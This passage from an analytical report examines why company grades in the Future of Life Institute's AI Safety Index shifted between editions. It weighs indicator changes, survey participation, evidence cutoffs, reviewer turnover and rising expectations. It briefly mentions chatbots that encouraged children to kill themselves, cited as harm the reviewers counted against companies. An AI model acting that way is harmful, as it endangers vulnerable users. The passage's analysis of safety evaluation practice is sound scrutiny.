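Reviewers may well have given the Statement less than a tenth of the weight in the Information Sharing grade. Anthropic got an A- in that domain in December 2025. If it had not endorsed the Statement, and reviewers had counted that as an F and weighted all ten indicators equally, its other nine indicators would have needed to average at least 4.1, above an A.

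Even if no company endorses the Statement, the indicator narrows the gaps between companies, because an extra F lowers an A average by four times as many points as a D average. But this could have changed the grades only in December 2025, when FLI introduced the indicator. After that, the indicator would change a company's grade only if the company changed its position or reviewers changed how much weight they gave the indicator.

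### From December 2025 to July 2026

FLI's claim of stability is strongest for the two latest editions, in which five of the six domains have the same indicators. The only change is that Current Harms gained two indicators, "Major Safety Incidents & Response" and "Military Use of AI". The first covers publicly reported cases in which a company's AI caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. The second covers a company's work for armed forces and the rules and safeguards that apply to that work.

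In the July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute describes both indicators as newly added, but it had included military use among the ten governance indicators in December 2024 and left it out of both 2025 editions. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Because the 2025 editions had no indicator for this, reviewers who relied on the list of indicators would have counted two years of change all at once in 2026, and in a domain other than governance.

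The other new indicator may have added less than it seems to, because reviewers had already held incidents against companies in December 2025, before any indicator covered them. Panel member Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher at HEC Montréal, publicly condemned chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, and FLI advised Google DeepMind to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, a chatbot company. If a reviewer had already marked a company down for such cases, they had no reason to do so again when the indicator was added.

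This is one reason why nobody outside the panel can compute the effect of an added indicator. Another is that reviewers choose their own weights, which FLI doesn't publish. We can still work out how large the effect would be under a given assumption:

- Change in the domain score = share of the weight on the new indicators × (average grade on the new indicators − average grade on the old ones)

Suppose a company averages 2.7 on the seven old indicators and gets an F on both new ones. With equal weights, the new indicators have two ninths of the weight, so the domain score falls by 0.6, from 2.7 to 2.1. The overall score falls by a sixth of that, or 0.10. The effect grows if reviewers care more about the new indicators:

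| Weight on the two new indicators | Fall in Current Harms | Fall in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Two ninths (equal weights) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One third | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| One half | 1.35 | 0.23 |

The example is close to the worst case. Anthropic had the best grade in Current Harms in December 2025, a C+, which means a score below 2.7. With equal weights, the two new indicators could not have lowered any company's overall score by more than 0.10. They could have raised the scores of low-scoring companies if reviewers thought their record on incidents and military work was better than their benchmark results.

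In Current Harms, grades rose for Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and fell for Meta and DeepSeek, while Google DeepMind and xAI kept the same letter grade. If the new indicators did pull grades down, something else offset the effect at most companies.

Reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still raised its grade from a C+ to a B-. If all nine indicators had equal weight and Anthropic had received an F on both new ones, the seven old ones would have had to average about 3.5, up from less than 2.7 half a year earlier. More likely, reviewers gave the new indicators little weight or judged Anthropic less harshly on them than the criticism suggests.

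The added indicators can't explain much of the common shift either. Overall scores fell by 0.16 on average in July 2026, and the whole Current Harms domain, with old and new indicators together, accounts for at most 0.05 of that. DeepSeek's drop from a D+ to a D- in the domain accounts for at most 0.17 of the 0.55 decline in its overall score. Meta's grade in the domain also fell two steps, but its overall score rose.

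Current Harms grades will probably stay difficult to compare across editions. One reviewer objected that the domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI plans to broaden it in future editions to cover harms that are harder to measure. Broadening the domain would make the grade more meaningful, but changes from earlier grades would be less informative about the companies.

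Grades in the Risk Assessment domain have changed considerably even though its six indicators have stayed the same since July 2025. In December 2025, six of seven companies' letter grades rose and none fell, and in July 2026, six of eight fell. DeepSeek went from a score of 0 to a D and back to an F. When FLI gave it the D, it was still advising the company to publish basic model evaluations.

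## Changes in the evidence shown to reviewers

Reviewers can also grade an unchanged indicator differently because FLI gives them different evidence. Some of this evidence comes only from the companies, and FLI can't check most of what they disclose. In December 2024, for example, Zhipu AI said in its answers to FLI's questionnaire that it watermarked its models' output, but FLI found no sign of this on the company's website. If Zhipu AI had ignored the questionnaire, reviewers would have seen no evidence of watermarks, even though its products would have been the same.

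More evidence can also lower a grade. FLI had no jailbreaking results for xAI or Zhipu AI in that edition, so reviewers could criticize OpenAI's models as especially easy to jailbreak without knowing whether those two companies' models were any better.

### Who answered the company survey

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
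| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public sources only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

"Public sources only" means the company replied by pointing FLI to material it had already published. The share of companies that answered rose from 33% to 43% and then to 63%, but fell to 56% in July 2026. That year, Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also did not respond, as Axios reported. Z.ai is the only company that has answered every time.

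### How answering can affect a grade

Answering the survey can raise a company's grade in three ways. Reviewers can give it credit for answering, they can learn facts it had not published, and the company can adopt a new practice so that it has something to report.

Companies get credit for answering the survey under Information Sharing, which has included survey participation as an indicator since July 2025. For this indicator, that edition's grading sheet showed either "None" or a link to the company's answers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic's entry was "None", but it still got an A- in the domain, which is at least 3.7 out of a possible 4.3. Answering could therefore have added at most 0.6 to its domain score and 0.10 to its overall score. If answering would have raised its domain grade only to an A, the overall gain would have been at most 0.05.

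New facts mostly affect other domains. In December 2025, 16 of the survey's 34 questions were about whistleblowing. The rest covered outside testing before release, companies' internal use of their own models, and their safety practices and teams. FLI copies relevant answers into each indicator's sheet, so an answer about whistleblowing counts toward Governance & Accountability.

Meta's governance grade rose from a D to a D+ in July 2026, when the company first answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute reported that Meta and Google DeepMind had either shared details of their whistleblowing policies in the survey or published something similar, such as an anonymous hotline. Reviewers gave credit for such policies, but they criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company. If Meta's policy was in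 place in 2025, part of the increase in its grade reflects disclosure alone.

A company can also hurt itself by answering candidly. In July 2026, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". FLI then advised it to assess the risks before broad internal use. OpenAI probably made this disclosure in the survey, which asks about both. Other companies may do the same or worse, but reviewers had no such admission from them.

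FLI wants companies to adopt new practices, and Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy may be an example. In July 2025, FLI urged the company to publish the policy. By December, Anthropic had answered the survey and promised to publish a version soon, and by July 2026 it had published one. Its governance grade rose from a B- to a B. The timing is consistent with FLI's questions influencing Anthropic, but the company may have had other reasons to publish.

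If a company stopped answering FLI, it would immediately lose the credit for answering, and reviewers might no longer see facts it had disclosed only to FLI, but any policy it had published would remain available to everyone.

### The companies that joined or left

Four companies have started answering FLI's questions since the first edition, and one has stopped. The table shows each company's Information Sharing grade next to this change. The ranges are based on the letter grades, and OpenAI's also uses its published score for December 2024.

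| Company | Change in participation | Information Sharing | Change in the domain score | Change in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined in July 2025 | D- to B | Up by 2.1 to 2.4 | +0.78 |
| Anthropic | Joined in December 2025 | A- to A- | Less than 0.3 either way | +0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Joined in December 2025 | B to C | Down by 0.7 to 1.3 | +0.32 |
| Meta | Joined in July 2026 | D- to D+ | Up by 0.3 to 1.0 | +0.22 |
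| xAI | Left in July 2026 | C to D | Down by 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.52 |

The grade changes at OpenAI, Meta and xAI may not show that participation matters a lot, because other companies' grades in the domain changed about as much in the same editions without any change in participation. In July 2025, Anthropic rose by at least 2.07 points and Google DeepMind by at least 1.87, though neither answered the survey. In July 2026, DeepSeek fell from a C- to a D-, as large a drop as xAI's, though it has never answered the survey. Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B- in the same edition, having answered both times.

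Google DeepMind's grade in the domain about transparency fell by a full letter in December 2025, even though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote on the web page for that edition that the company had "improved in transparency by completing the AI Safety Index survey". FLI had just moved lobbying into this domain, and reviewers disliked Google DeepMind's lobbying, so that may have outweighed any credit for the survey.

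Five cases would be few even if they all showed the same pattern. Companies also choose whether to answer the survey, and whatever leads them to answer may affect their grades directly. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude toward the risks of advanced AI had shifted after its leadership changed. New leaders who take risk more seriously might both answer FLI's questions and improve the company's safety work. The company's grade would then rise even if reviewers ignored the survey.

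The figures don't show whether answering the survey raises a company's grade. FLI could measure any effect by asking a few reviewers to grade a company without its survey answers and comparing their grades with those of the other reviewers. For xAI, we can at least say that Information Sharing accounted for between 0.12 and 0.22 of the 0.52-point fall in its overall grade.

### The penalty for not answering in December 2024

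The one-step penalty for not engaging with the survey normally lowered a company's overall score by 0.05 to 0.07 points. But a step from a D- to an F lowers the domain score by 0.7 points and would have lowered the overall score by 0.12.

FLI doesn't name the penalized companies in its description of the penalty. OpenAI was almost certainly one of them, because FLI wrote that the company had "decided not to support this project". OpenAI's published score in the domain was 0.88, a D-. If FLI had taken off 0.3, the step from a D to a D-, OpenAI would have scored 1.18 in the domain without the penalty. Its overall score would have been 1.37 instead of 1.32, which is a D+ in both cases.

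It is less clear how the rule applied to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which replied only by pointing to public material. FLI may have counted that as engagement, or it may have penalized them for giving no substantial answers. The penalty would not have changed the overall letter grade for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but it may be the reason Meta received an F. Adding back 0.05 to Meta's score of 0.65 gives 0.70, the cutoff for a D-.

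The Future of Life Institute did not mention a fixed penalty in its July 2025 methodology or the two later reports. It seems to have dropped the penalty when it made participation an indicator. Removing the penalty probably accounts for about 0.05 of OpenAI's 0.78 gain that summer, separate from any credit OpenAI received for answering.

The old rule was crude, but readers at least knew how much it could lower a company's grade. The later methodology sections also don't repeat FLI's instruction against marking a company down twice. A company that stays silent can now lose points under Information Sharing for not answering and under Governance & Accountability for lack of evidence.

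### Other changes in the sheets

| Part of the evidence | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Section on Chinese regulation | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Comparison with the EU Code of Practice | – | – | Added | Kept |
| Comparison with US state laws | – | – | – | Added |

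FLI made its largest cut to the survey in July 2025. The original 85 questions had covered seven subjects. FLI shortened the list to concentrate on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, and dropped the sections on cybersecurity and current harms. Zhipu AI had used the earlier survey to tell FLI about its watermarks, but the new one had no obvious place for that information. Zhipu AI's grade in Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D that summer. The missing evidence may have contributed, but FLI had also changed many of the indicators in that domain.

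FLI kept the questions the same in December 2025 to show changes over time. In July 2026 it revised two questions about outside evaluators to make companies describe any financial or governance ties, or commercial dependence, between themselves and their evaluators. Reviewers then complained that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered their evaluators financial compensation and that other companies disclosed too little about evaluators' independence.

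The new questions could have lowered Risk Assessment grades even at companies that treated their evaluators as before, but they are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F without answering the survey, and reviewers had already criticized Google DeepMind in December for choosing and paying its own evaluators.

FLI has also changed where it gets some of its evidence. In July 2026 SaferAI gave FLI the evidence behind its own ratings of safety frameworks, and FLI used that evidence in building the grading sheets. For safety research, FLI has used a list from AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He last updated the list in September 2025, so FLI had to find more of the recent papers itself for the July 2026 edition. Either change could affect which documents reviewers see, even if the companies publish at the same rate.

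### New models and old benchmarks

Grades in Risk Assessment and Current Harms depend heavily on which model the Future of Life Institute (FLI) treats as a company's flagship. In December 2025, FLI listed the flagships as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. It named none for Meta.

Anthropic's uplift trials show why this choice matters. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one on its flagship model. In December FLI listed the absence of a trial in Anthropic's latest risk assessment as a deterioration. But the flagship was now Sonnet 4.5, and a company might reasonably skip an expensive trial if a new model is only slightly more capable than one it has already tested. Reviewers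 can't judge from the missing trial alone whether Anthropic's conduct got worse, because that depends on how much riskier Sonnet 4.5 was.

Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade rose from a C+ to a B in December despite the missing trial. By July 2026, no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model FLI had selected.

xAI's grade in Current Harms fell from a D+ to an F in December 2025, which took at least 0.10 off its overall score. FLI had changed both the model and some of the tests. Grok 4 had come out too late for the July grades, and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks were new. The lower grade may mean that Grok 4 was less safe than its predecessor, and xAI would be responsible for that because it chose to release the model. It may also mean that the new benchmarks exposed weaknesses that earlier models had shared. Running the same benchmarks on both models would separate the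 two explanations.

By contrast, a new flagship model can't explain DeepSeek's large gain in December, because R1 had been available since January 2025, well before the July cutoff.

FLI did keep three older benchmarks, HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, in all of the last three editions. In July 2026 it still cited the 2024 papers for AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. Keeping a test makes results easier to compare across editions, but an old test may stop distinguishing between new models. One reviewer in July 2026 considered passing the benchmarks "basic functionality", so a company probably could not have gained much by improving its results further.

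### Laws and codes beside the evidence

FLI acknowledged in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Companies score higher on the Index for regulating themselves and publishing what they do, but Chinese companies have less reason to make voluntary commitments because their government already regulates generative AI. FLI's report warned readers about this, but FLI had not yet given reviewers an account of the Chinese rules.

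In December 2025, each domain's sheet added a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. Reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that the rules require, including content labeling and incident reporting. A company that had already followed such a rule for a year could have gained credit in December only because reviewers had learned about the rule.

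The summaries can also lower a company's grades. In July 2026, reviewers read in the Risk Assessment sheet that no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced AI. Any reviewer who had assumed that the law covered those risks had a reason to grade the Chinese companies lower. Since FLI used the summaries in both editions, their presence alone can't explain why these companies' grades rose in December and fell again in July.

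In December 2025, FLI also began listing the relevant commitments from the EU Code of Practice beside the indicators. In July 2026, it added provisions from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, some of which had yet to take effect. FLI told reviewers to treat all this as background, not as a grading standard.

Reviewers who see a list of legal duties may give a company less credit for publishing a safety framework if a law requires one. But if the state laws had made reviewers much stricter in July 2026, we would expect the American companies' grades to have fallen the most. They fell by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.30 for the three Chinese companies, and most of the American drop was xAI's. The new comparison with state laws is therefore a poor explanation for that edition's common shift.

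### What the evidence cutoffs leave out

FLI stops collecting evidence a few weeks before it publishes an edition. For the July 2025 edition, it sent reviewers the evidence sheets on the day of the cutoff, 24 June, and gave them until 9 July to complete their reviews. For the December 2025 edition, reviewers had from 10 to 20 November. A change in grade can therefore reflect events that happened before the previous edition came out but after its evidence cutoff.

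For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed OpenAI's decision to sign the EU Code of Practice among the events that came too late for the July 2025 grades, along with the release of Grok 4 and Meta's announcement that it would pursue superintelligence. By December, FLI had made the Code an indicator, so OpenAI could receive credit for a decision it had made several months earlier.

The delay matters most when companies release models quickly. A Grok 4.1 user who looked up xAI's December 2025 grade saw one based on Grok 4.

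The cutoff for the July 2026 edition was 3 June, but FLI's report also discusses later events. Its introduction mentions OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took place on 26 June. This is harmless if FLI only meant to describe the state of the industry. But one later event may have affected the grades. FLI praised OpenAI for calling for global institutions that could slow down AI development, and it cites a plan the company published on 8 June as the source for that position.

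OpenAI may have said something similar before the cutoff. But reviewers only received the sheets on 3 June, and if they took as long as in earlier editions, they were still grading when the plan came out. FLI controls what goes into the sheets, but news from elsewhere can still influence reviewers. The plan might have contributed to the rise in OpenAI's Existential Safety grade from a D to a D+.

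Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed safety incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and announced pauses in training. The July 2026 grades don't reflect these events, so they aren't evidence of how well a company handled them. If FLI covers the events in the next edition, a single grade may have to reflect both an incident and whatever the company did to prevent another one.

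## Changes in the review panel and its standards

Reviewers can also give different grades to the same evidence. Eleven experts have served on the panel, and only four have graded all four editions.

| Reviewer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David Krueger, machine learning researcher, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
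| Tegan Maharaj, machine learning researcher, HEC Montréal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jessica Newman, AI governance researcher, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist, University of Montreal | Yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, philosopher, Carnegie Mellon | Yes | – | – | – |
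| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, computer scientist, MIT | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sharon Li, computer scientist, Wisconsin–Madison | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Trager, AI governance researcher, Oxford | – | – | – | Yes |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Six of the seven reviewers on the July 2026 panel had also served in December. Trager was new, and two of December's eight reviewers, Newman and Hadfield-Menell, had left. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the panel "largely unchanged". In its methodology section, FLI thanks Trager for joining but doesn't mention the two departures.

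### How far turnover can move a score

Suppose that all reviewers grade every domain and that the six who stayed don't change their minds about a company. Suppose also that the two who left had graded it *d* points higher on average than those six, and that the newcomer grades it *e* points higher than the six do on average. The old panel of eight then had an average *d*/4 points above that of the six, and the new panel of seven has an average *e*/7 points above it.

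- Change in the score = *e*/7 − *d*/4

If the two reviewers who left were half a point more generous than the others (*d* = 0.5) and the new reviewer is half a point stricter (*e* = −0.5), the company's score falls by about 0.20. That is more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud lost in July 2026. A gap of 0.42 in each direction, about the distance from a C+ to a B-, would produce the whole average fall of 0.16. Turnover could just as easily have raised the scores, since nobody outside FLI knows whether the departing reviewers were generous or strict. FLI says it keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid.

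A half-point gap between reviewers is realistic, at least for companies at the bottom of the table. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI the same Safety Frameworks score, 0.35, when none of them had published a framework. No grade lies between an F and a D-, so at least one reviewer must have given each company an F and at least one other a D- or better. Reviewers therefore differed by at least 0.7 points in how they graded the same lack of a framework.

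Turnover can have a larger effect when fewer people grade a domain. If two of the six reviewers who stayed graded a domain, joined first by the two who left and later by the newcomer, the same half-point gaps would lower its score by 0.42. If neither the departing reviewers nor the newcomer graded it, turnover would have no effect. FLI assigns domains by expertise but doesn't publish who graded each one. In the first edition, it chose separate groups of reviewers for Existential Safety and Current Harms.

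So a domain can get new graders even when the panel stays the same. Only two people seem to have graded most domains in July 2025. If more people graded a domain in December, some of the added graders may have been longstanding panel members who had not graded it recently.

Turnover explains the average change less well in the earlier editions. Between the July and December 2025 editions, two people joined the panel and nobody left. If everyone graded everything, the newcomers would have had to grade companies almost a full letter above the other six to produce the average gain of 0.24. In July 2025, half-point gaps could have added about 0.23 of the average gain of 0.32. But nearly all of that gain came from the two domains with new indicators, and a more generous panel would probably have raised grades in more domains.

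### What an absolute scale holds constant

FLI tries to limit such differences by giving reviewers a written scale. In the December 2024 scale for Risk Assessment, an A required a detailed, externally verified understanding of all the risks of a company's systems. A B required very rigorous, state-of-the-art testing in every risk domain, with some outside assurance. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to show how large the risks are, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged in assessing risk.

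An absolute scale makes editions easier to compare. A company's grade doesn't have to fall just because its competitors have improved, and a new reviewer can use the same definitions as their predecessor. The Future of Life Institute also argues that such scales ensure consistent expectations whatever a company's size or location. Three differently composed panels gave Anthropic overall scores within 0.03 of one another, which is some evidence of consistency, although its domain grades moved much more.

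But reviewers have to use their own judgment, because the definitions don't specify exactly where "serious" effort begins. Some of the terms also become harder to meet as the technology advances. State-of-the-art testing is harder in 2026 than it was in 2024, and "all risks" covers more once a model can do more. A company that repeats its 2024 tests on a 2026 model can therefore earn a lower grade on an unchanged scale.

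FLI has also described the standard differently over time:

- In December 2024, it told reviewers that stronger capabilities probably pose more risk, so they should hold industry leaders and larger companies to a higher standard.
- In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute referred to "fixed performance standards".
- In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute referred to "absolute performance standards".
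- In July 2026, it wrote that the scales kept expectations consistent "regardless of company size or geography".

The first and last of these conflict. A reviewer who followed both would have demanded more of OpenAI than of xAI in 2024 but the same of both in 2026, which would have helped OpenAI's grade relative to xAI's. In July 2025, the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) gained 0.50 on average, only slightly more than the 0.45 gained by Meta and xAI. We might expect a larger difference if FLI had dropped the 2024 instruction by then.

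FLI had planned to go further and give xAI and Zhipu AI a bonus for being smaller. It dropped the bonus for simplicity and wrote in its first report that doing so did not change the ranking. The report describes the bonus as a third of a grade step in one place and a third of a point in another. A third of a point would have lifted Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI's 1.32, so FLI's statement holds only for the smaller bonus, at least with the corrected scores.

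The sheets also encouraged reviewers to compare companies. In December 2024, FLI color-coded differences in performance for several indicators and marked some of the best and worst results, although it asked reviewers not to grade on a curve. It also let them use any outside knowledge, so a new reviewer brings different information as well as different grading standards.

### The fall in Risk Assessment in July 2026

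If the July 2026 panel had simply been stricter, grades should have fallen in most domains. The next table shows how many of the eight companies graded in both editions moved up or down a letter.

| Domain | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential Safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
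| Information Sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The common shift appeared only in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing. In Existential Safety, five companies already had an F and could not drop a letter, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI rose. Grades in Current Harms and Safety Frameworks also rose more often than they fell. A panel that had become stricter about everything therefore does not fit this pattern well, though a few stricter graders in the first three domains could have produced it.

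Risk Assessment is the best domain for detecting an effect of changes in the panel or its standards, because its six indicators did not change. Anthropic and OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+, and xAI dropped from a D to a D-. All three Chinese companies dropped to an F: Z.ai from a D+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud from a D. Google DeepMind kept its C+, and only Meta improved.

An equal reduction for every company can't explain all of these changes, because Z.ai fell by more than 0.6 and Meta rose. A fall of slightly more than 0.3 but less than 0.4 would fit the other six companies' letter grades, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI were both within 0.1 of the bottom of a B in December, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were within 0.1 of the bottom of a D, and Google DeepMind was within 0.1 of the top of a C+. That would be a coincidence, so the six companies probably fell by different amounts. If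 the graders were stricter, then, they were probably stricter with some companies than with others.

The longer record makes the December 2025 grades look like the unusual ones.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D | D- |
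| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D+ | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D | F |

Risk Assessment grades improved modestly between July 2025 and July 2026, with four companies' letter grades rising and none falling. The July 2026 fall appears only in comparison with the December 2025 edition, in which six of seven companies improved. Any explanation of the fall should therefore also explain the December rise.

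The December grades are also hard to reconcile with FLI's advice. Under the 2024 scale, Anthropic's B would mean very rigorous testing in all risk domains with outside assurance. But that December, FLI advised Anthropic to move beyond fragmented tests of weak validity and bring in credibly independent evaluators. That sounds more like a C, which means a serious effort with notable limitations.

A change in who graded the domain could explain both movements. DeepSeek scored 0 in July 2025, so everyone who graded it then gave it an F. If there were two such reviewers, and they gave it an F again in December while the other six panel members also graded it, those six needed to average only 1.33, about a D+, to bring the score up to a D. Four of the six would have been on the panel in July without grading this domain, so the grade could have risen by a full letter mostly because of existing panel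 members, without any reviewer changing their mind.

If DeepSeek's only graders in December had been the same two reviewers as before and the two newcomers, both newcomers would have had to give it about a C. They would have been crediting DeepSeek with a serious effort while FLI was asking it for basic model evaluations. The explanation is much more plausible if the veteran members' assignments also changed.

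### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai and DeepSeek have had the clearest swings. The next table breaks them down by domain.

| Domain | Z.ai: July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | DeepSeek: July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | D+ | F | F | D | F |
| Current Harms | D | D | C- | D- | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
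| Governance & Accountability | D+ | D | F | D+ | D | F |
| Information Sharing | D | C- | D | F | C- | D- |
| Overall score | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Higher grades in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing accounted for much of both companies' rise in December 2025, including 0.33 to 0.55 points of DeepSeek's 0.65-point gain. Both companies' Governance grades fell.

The five American companies gained 0.11 on average in December, while Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.58. Even if a cause common to all companies added 0.11 to every score, it would leave 0.47 of the Chinese companies' gain unexplained. Yi Zeng and Sharon Li joined the panel for the December edition, and FLI also added its summaries of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets. Zeng serves on a national committee for AI governance in China, so he would have known the Chinese rules well without the summaries. A reviewer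 who understands the Chinese companies' situation better might give them higher grades, which would make the grades more accurate but less comparable with July's.

The summaries are a more plausible single cause of the extra 0.47 than the new reviewers, because they would require a smaller change from each reviewer. If the new reviewers alone caused it and everyone graded everything, they would have had to grade the two companies about 1.9 points above the other six reviewers, or nearly two letters. If the summaries caused it, all eight reviewers would have had to raise their grades by less than half a letter. The increase may also have had more than one cause. Z.ai had agreed to let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, which is directly relevant to Risk Assessment. FLI cited no comparable change in DeepSeek's testing.

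The newcomers and the summaries were both still there in July 2026, so they can't explain the fall. Reviewers may have given the rules less weight the second time. In its December highlights for Z.ai, FLI praised the company's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In July 2026, FLI reported that reviewers considered complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. The two judgments can both be right, since emergency response and long-term strategy are different subjects, but they suggest that the panel had become less impressed by companies that leave safety to the state.

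The July 2026 sheet also contained little evidence to support higher Risk Assessment grades for these companies. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the entries on biological and cyber risks read "Not Mentioned". Z.ai had published a cybersecurity benchmark result for GLM-5, but FLI noted that the result was unrelated to risk assessment. An F fits this evidence under the 2024 scale, so the D is harder to explain.

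When there is so little evidence, a grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat the lack of it. In July 2026, FLI reported that reviewers disagreed about this in Governance & Accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A panel with a different balance of these views could lower a company's grade from a D to an F even if nothing had changed at the company.

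DeepSeek may not stay in the Index long enough to settle the matter. It had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose the companies for July 2026, but FLI kept it for "one additional iteration".

### Newer models or higher expectations

Risk Assessment grades could have fallen because the graders changed, because companies tested their newer models less well, or because reviewers expected more. Weaker testing is a plausible cause at xAI. Reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in its assessment, including missing data on whether its model could carry out AI research, and the company assigned no risk level to Grok 4.1.

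This explanation is less convincing for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute praised the company in December for assessing a wider range of risks in more detail than its peers, and praised the breadth of its risk assessment again in July. OpenAI ran at least seven kinds of biological tests and four kinds of cyber tests on GPT-5.5, and outside organizations, including the UK and US government institutes, also evaluated the model. OpenAI released the same version it had tested.

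Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, although it described the changes, and FLI had to take some of its evidence from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind still kept its C+, while OpenAI dropped from a B. OpenAI's admission that outside testing came after broad internal use may have hurt its grade. These details cover only part of the domain, but they don't suggest that OpenAI tested less than before.

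The same tests can also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had solved nearly all of its "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's set that those tests had also stopped being informative. When a model solves every exercise, the results don't show how much more it can do. Reviewers can then reasonably give a lower grade for the same amount of testing, because the company knows less about its model's limits.

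The risks had also grown by the July 2026 edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos could by then find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance, for less than $50 in some runs. Testing that seemed adequate for a weaker model may not seem adequate for one like this. In December 2025, Stuart Russell asked companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. This standard doesn't depend on what competitors do, but companies will need stronger safeguards to meet it as their models become more capable.

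However, the overall scores of the companies with the strongest models fell the least, and Anthropic and OpenAI improved in Existential Safety, where the danger from more capable models matters most. If reviewers' expectations had risen with capabilities in every domain, these companies should have lost the most. Higher expectations would explain the fall in Risk Assessment grades, but not the rise six months earlier.

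The retreat from safety pledges, which Axios emphasized, explains this drop even less well, because Risk Assessment covers tests rather than pledges. Pause pledges belong under Safety Frameworks, where Meta's and Anthropic's grades both rose.

The simplest explanation for both the rise and the fall is a change in who graded Risk Assessment. Higher expectations probably also contributed to the changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades. FLI could check this without naming any reviewers by comparing average grades from only those who graded the domain both times. Until it does, OpenAI's drop from a B to a C+ is weak evidence that the company's testing got worse.

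## Changes in what the companies did

The remaining possible cause is that a company changed what it did about safety. FLI's reports contain enough detail to check this for some of the grades. A reader who wants to credit a grade change to conduct can apply five tests:

- A dated act: the company did something specific between the evidence cutoffs of the two editions.
- A matching domain: the grade moved in the domain that covers the act.
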